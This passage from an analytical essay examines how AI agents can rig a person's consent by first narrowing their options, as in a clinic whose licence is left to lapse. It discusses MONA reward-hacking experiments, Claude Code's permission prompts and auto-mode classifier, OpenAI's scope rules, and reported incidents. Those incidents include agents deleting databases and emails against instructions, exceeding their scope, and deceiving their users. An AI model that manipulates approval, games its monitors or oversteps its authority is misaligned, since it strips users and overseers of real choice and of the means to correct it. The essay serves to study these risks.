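where *r* is the immediate reward for action *a* in state *s*, and *A* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer at the time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence later approvals. It still has an incentive to influence the present one, for example by making a bad step look good.

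They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings.

- **Writing tests:** a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and training rewards it for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests and better on a separate set of thorough ones.
- **Reviewing loans:** a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides using only the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. With ordinary training, the model described applicants of some nationalities in gloomier terms, and then used the tone to decide. With MONA it did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
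- **Pushing boxes:** an agent in a gridworld should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. With a long enough planning horizon, it learned to block the camera and push in a second box. With MONA it didn't.

The loan setting is the closest to the clinic's. One step quietly shapes the basis for the next decision, and neither step looks wrong alone. In both language-model settings, the two methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far back each one assigned credit.

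However, the result depends on how the overseer forms its judgement. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by passing it to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and checking the outcome. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of the text, and the cheating returned. A company would make the same mistake if it scored each of its agent's steps by whether a simulated clinic would then approve the switch, because turning off the renewal would score very well.

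MONA keeps the agent within plans that its overseer understands, which protects the clinic only if the overseer is looking after the clinic's interests. If the overseers work for the company selling the new system and approve whatever helps the sale, MONA will train the agent to prepare the clinic to say yes.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't find a good strategy that people don't recognise as good, such as the move by the program AlphaGo that baffled expert Go players until after the game. It also can't prevent cheating within a single step. If one command both cancels the licence and sends the request, the agent gets the immediate reward for the yes, so the steps must be small enough for the overseer to judge. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct most cheating.

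*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up in the same box-pushing world, suggests that the approval signal may be the hard part in practice. In the original data, a neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so these agents had mostly failed to learn the task. We can't tell whether they would have started cheating once they became competent.

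### Why a rule about the request alone can backfire

The clinic's case gives a simple formal argument for a consent rule that covers preparatory actions. Suppose the agent gains *g* if the clinic switches and loses *c* by arranging the lapse. With no consent rule at all, the agent just makes the switch, and the clinic ends up with 80 instead of 90.

Suppose a rule requires the agent to get the clinic's approval for the switch, but for nothing else. If the agent asks honestly, the clinic refuses and the agent gains 0. If it lets the licence lapse first, it gains *g* − *c*. The agent therefore does better by letting the licence lapse whenever *g* is greater than *c*, and *c* is close to 0 because the agent only has to turn off a renewal.

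So the rule fails to prevent the switch and gives the agent a new reason to let the licence lapse. The clinic still ends up with 80, but if the new system fails, it will have 50 to fall back on instead of the 90 it would have had without the consent rule.

The argument assumes an agent that pursues its reward and can predict the clinic's answer. An agent that cares about the clinic for other reasons might never rearrange the circumstances to get a yes. But the reward for a yes exists either way, and a rule that is safe only for agents with good motives doesn't add much.

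A legal standstill wouldn't cover the lapse, so the rule has to either prevent preparation or remove its benefit, and it can do that in three places.

### Consent for every step

Under this design, the agent asks for the clinic's approval before doing anything that could affect the clinic's later choices. In principle this is the strongest protection. The agent has changed nothing when it first asks, so the clinic's answer doesn't reflect any pressure from the agent. Every later change also has the clinic's approval.

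In practice, the clinic may approve forty small losses without considering their total, or it may stop reading the requests. The design also works only when the agent recognises that it is taking a step. It doesn't cover bugs, and an agent that neglects to renew a licence may not realise it has done anything it should ask about.

### No incentive to prepare the answer

Path-specific objectives and MONA both set formal conditions on how an approval comes about. They need no extra requests from the agent. Their great advantage over any kind of checking is that they can work even when nobody would notice that the agent had rearranged the circumstances.

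But an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) make the same point about manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A model may have learned manipulative habits from human writing in its training data, whatever its later training rewarded. A bug can also cause harm without any incentive. And the clinic can't inspect how the company trained its agent, so it would have to take the company's word for it.

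### A test of the whole path at the request

The third design lets the agent work freely and checks its record when it asks for approval. The checker measures how far the value of refusing has fallen below the inaction baseline, leaving out changes the clinic knowingly authorised. If it has fallen, the approval doesn't count until somebody repairs the damage.

This test covers accidents and small losses because it depends on the result, not the motive. It can also discourage the agent from arranging a lapse. If approval given after a lapse is worthless to the agent, arranging one yields −*c* instead of *g* − *c*. This works only if the agent can't fool the test and training or instructions make the agent respond to it.

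The test's main weakness is that it may find the damage too late. If nobody can restore the licence, ignoring the clinic's approval would only hurt the clinic. Applying the test also requires estimating what would have happened without the agent, which gets harder the longer the agent has been at work.

The table shows how the designs deal with the main variations on the clinic's case.

| What the agent did | Consent for every step | No incentive to prepare | Test of the whole path |
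|---|---|---|---|
| Let the licence lapse on purpose | clinic can refuse beforehand | agent has no reason to do it | caught, but after the lapse |
| Let it lapse through a bug | missed | missed | caught, but after the lapse |
| Made refusing worse by 1, forty times | forty requests, each easy to approve | agent has no reason to do it | caught at the request |
| Reorganised the records as the clinic asked | fine, if it explained the effect first | allowed | fine, if there is a record of what the clinic knew |
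| Steered the staff's preferences | missed, unless influence counts as a step | less likely, if training protects preferences | missed, unless the test covers preferences |
| Improved the new system | needs a request | allowed, if training protects only the value of refusing | allowed |

A consent constraint therefore has to cover preparatory actions, but it needn't require consent to each of them. Prior consent seems worthwhile for steps that lower the value of refusing and are hard to undo, such as letting an irreplaceable licence lapse or deleting the only backup. For other steps, a test applied when approval is requested is less of a burden and catches more. Training that removes the incentive to rearrange the circumstances can't replace these safeguards, but it would make them less likely to face a system determined to get around them.

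Someone other than the agent has to keep the record that the test relies on, because an agent with a reason to arrange the lapse has the same reason to omit it from the record.

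## What deployed AI agents and their rules show

Companies that run AI agents already keep a log of the requests their users approved, which is one record of consent. Anthropic has published figures from Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software on a programmer's computer. The figures show a good deal about how people answer an agent's requests, but little about whether the agent had already made it harder to refuse.

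### Prompts, standing grants and automatic approval

In the simplest arrangement, the agent stops before each command or file change, shows the user what it is about to do, and waits for an answer. The user judges that one step as things stand at that moment.

Because people tire of this, many agents also offer standing grants. A user who clicks "Always Allow" won't see that kind of request again. Li, Khabra and colleagues point out in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) that the grant often applies to a tool, whatever the agent later does with it. In their example, an agent answering a customer's enquiry asks to search for prices. The user gives the search tool standing permission, and the agent later uses it to search the user's whole home folder.

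Many people give Claude Code standing permission to run shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of command-line users had written a rule allowing every shell command by June 2026, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

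In the third arrangement, another model, the classifier, approves the agent's actions. Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The classifier checks actions that might do damage and blocks those it judges too risky. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

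In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier estimates whether the user's instructions already cover an action. Its answer is not really consent, because nobody has agreed to anything new. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

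This could help the clinic. A manager who answers today has to compare 80 with 50, while a check against last month's instructions should give the same result whatever has happened to the licence since. But the protection ends once the manager says yes, because that answer becomes one of the instructions the classifier reads.

Interpreting instructions is also where the classifier most often fails. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to tidy up proposed code changes does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar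 one, as Enoch's doubts about consent in stages would lead us to expect.

### Saying yes without reading

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate could be sensible.

To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

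Anthropic was comparing its own new product with the alternative, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. But low stakes alone don't explain the decline during a session, because the stakes stayed the same. The decline may partly reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, if people who click through quickly see more prompts.

The study measures attention, not pressure. Clearer prompts would have helped the testers, who didn't know what they were approving, but not the clinic, which already knew.

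Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may have chosen different modes for different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole gap.

### What people let an agent do

Sharing personal data gives people more to think about than approving a command. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes a study in which a simulated assistant asked participants for data while doing tasks such as booking travel. The article does not give the number of participants.

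About 95% of users allowed automatic sharing at least once, and about 90% shared something the task did not need. They were more careful with sensitive data and withheld Social Security numbers almost half the time, even when the task required them. When the assistant asked for data that didn't belong in the task, the share of users choosing "share always" fell from roughly 83% to 74%.

So people do react to a request that looks wrong, but the clinic's request would look sensible.

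The researchers also trained a model to predict people's answers. Its predictions were correct about 85% of the time across more than 7,000 decisions, and over 94% of the time when limited to high-confidence cases. A system like this could save people many interruptions, but it learns from answers they have already given. If an agent got some of those answers by making refusal difficult, the model will overestimate how willing these people are to agree.

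Li and colleagues tried to improve the choices that permission prompts offer. Their program, ConLeash, lets a user limit a standing permission, for instance to searches in one folder, and asks again when the agent goes further. In a study of only 16 people, participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones under the ordinary prompts, and 15 preferred ConLeash. In records of 50 real agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 times an agent crossed a limit. The limits help keep a user's approval from covering things the user never considered, but ConLeash doesn't measure how much the agent's permitted steps have reduced the value of saying no.

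### Refusing when the work is half done

Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action.

Anthropic thinks this is because people examine plans more closely. Another possible reason is that people lose almost nothing by rejecting a plan, since the agent hasn't changed anything yet. A plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a revision. Anthropic's figures don't separate these reasons or show how approval varies with the amount of work an agent has already done.

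Suppose a company asks an agent to convert 1,000 customer records to a new format. After converting 600, the agent asks to replace the company's program for reading records, which can't open the new format. If the company refuses, its staff must convert the 600 records back or keep two programs running. As with the clinic's agent that had moved half the appointment book, the work already done makes refusing harder, even if nobody intended any pressure.

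Programmers can undo an agent's edits in seconds because they keep their files under version control, which stores earlier versions. Anthropic relies on this when it lets Claude change files inside a project without consulting the classifier. Restoring an earlier version can't unsend an email to a patient or reverse a lapsed licence. Figures from coding may therefore understate how much half-finished work affects people's answers in other fields.

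An approval log can't show how much the agent's earlier work influenced the user's approval, because it doesn't record what the user would have said before the agent began. A company could find out more by asking at the outset, "If this turns out to require a new program, would you want it?", and comparing the answer with the later one. People also change their minds for good reasons, such as seeing the first 600 records work well, so a different answer would only be a reason to investigate.

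### The developers' rules

OpenAI (2025) set rules for agents in the October version of its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. An agent must keep to a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy", which defines the goals it may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The agent may not go outside this scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

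Every scope needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one. OpenAI also wanted scopes written in a form the platform can check, which would give the clinic a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

Under a second rule, the agent should "minimize side effects — especially irreversible ones". In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help clearing out old promotional emails and newsletters. The agent should show her which newsletters it would cancel before cancelling any, and archive the old emails instead of deleting them so that she can still change her mind.

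Before an irreversible step, the agent should also prepare in case someone stops it, for example by making a backup or writing down how to reverse what it has done. This partly solves the problem with treating inaction as safe. If the agent has kept a working copy of the appointment book, it can stop halfway and the clinic can still see its appointments.

The scope rule implies a moralized baseline, because the test is whether the user authorised the agent's conduct. The clinic's agent would break the rule by turning off the renewal, unless doing so was within its scope.

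However, neither rule requires the agent to discount an approval that follows a breach. If an agent needs a wider scope, it should notify the user and ask. On a literal reading, the clinic's yes would widen the scope to include the switch, even though the agent had broken the rules to get that yes.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, explaining that models taking more consequential actions must understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar overall but notes that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from "root" to "user" level. This means a user can now explicitly override it, which nobody using a model can do with a root-level rule.

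This may change little, since users could already agree to side effects as part of the scope. But under the 2025 definitions, developers who build on OpenAI's models can override user-level rules too. If that still holds, the company selling the clinic its new system could relax a rule that protects the clinic.

Mowshowitz also mentions a new note that models should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. The note could arguably apply to an agent that needs approval to switch the clinic and so makes switching the only sensible choice.

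Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic's instructions to the auto mode classifier are more specific. Anything the agent chooses to do on its own is "unauthorized until the user says otherwise", and a request isn't authorised just because it relates to the user's goal. This baseline is moralized too, but the classifier applies it to one action at a time.

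The table applies these arrangements to the clinic's licence.

| Arrangement | What it compares an action with | Agent turns off the renewal | Agent forgets to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before each action | the situation at that moment | clinic can refuse, if it reads the prompt | no prompt |
| Standing grant | what the user once allowed | goes ahead, if the grant covers it | no prompt |
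| OpenAI's 2025 scope rule | what the user authorised | forbidden, unless within scope | a failure at the task, but not clearly a breach of scope |
| Auto mode | what the user authorised | probably blocked, if hard to undo | no action to check |

The last column is a weakness in all four. The American rule on historic buildings avoids part of it by covering deliberate omissions.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

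OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, partly because of behaviour of this kind. It confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what someone had asked without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done.

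An agent with both faults would be particularly bad for consent, because it could change the clinic's options without permission and then leave the change out of its request. But the two poor results don't establish that the model did both in the same task, or that it overstepped in order to influence anyone's answer. Both results also come from tests before release, so they are evidence of what the model tended to do, not of harm to customers.

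Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, it tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes both cases to overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to help but took more initiative than the user intended. Anthropic describes the same pattern in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6.

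Auto mode stopped some later attempts inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another case, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account. The mistake would have done no immediate damage, but an agent with such control could change far more before its next request. Anderson's advice to look at how a coercer acquires power applies here, even if Claude did not intend to coerce anyone.

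Li and colleagues list more serious incidents. A coding agent running on Claude in the Cursor programming tool deleted a company's production database and all its backups with one command, despite instructions not to do anything destructive. Another agent, OpenClaw, deleted a researcher's emails after the researcher told it not to. In 2025, Google's Antigravity reportedly erased a user's entire drive while approving its own actions.

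These cases show that agents sometimes remove options people wanted to keep, and that written instructions don't reliably stop them. Most differ from the clinic's case in that the agent acted without asking for consent, so it wasn't removing options to obtain it. If the agent that deleted the database had then offered to rebuild it on a different system, the company would have been choosing among the options left after the deletion. The company's agreement would be suspect on Enoch's account, or on Dougherty's as extended to earlier damage, even if the deletion was an honest mistake.

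Intentions are harder to document. Anthropic distinguishes agents that are overeager or make honest mistakes from agents that outsiders have hijacked and agents that pursue their own goals. When it introduced auto mode, it said it was not seeing the last kind in practice at the time. That is the developer's own judgement about agents' goals, which are seldom clear from a log of actions. Training can also reward an agent for whatever leads to approval, the problem MONA addresses, even if the agent never states a plan.

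A deliberate case like the clinic's might never reach an incident log. The record of the work would show a change to a renewal setting, some days of ordinary work, then an accurate request to switch systems and the clinic's approval. The task would seem to have gone well unless somebody connected the setting change with the approval.
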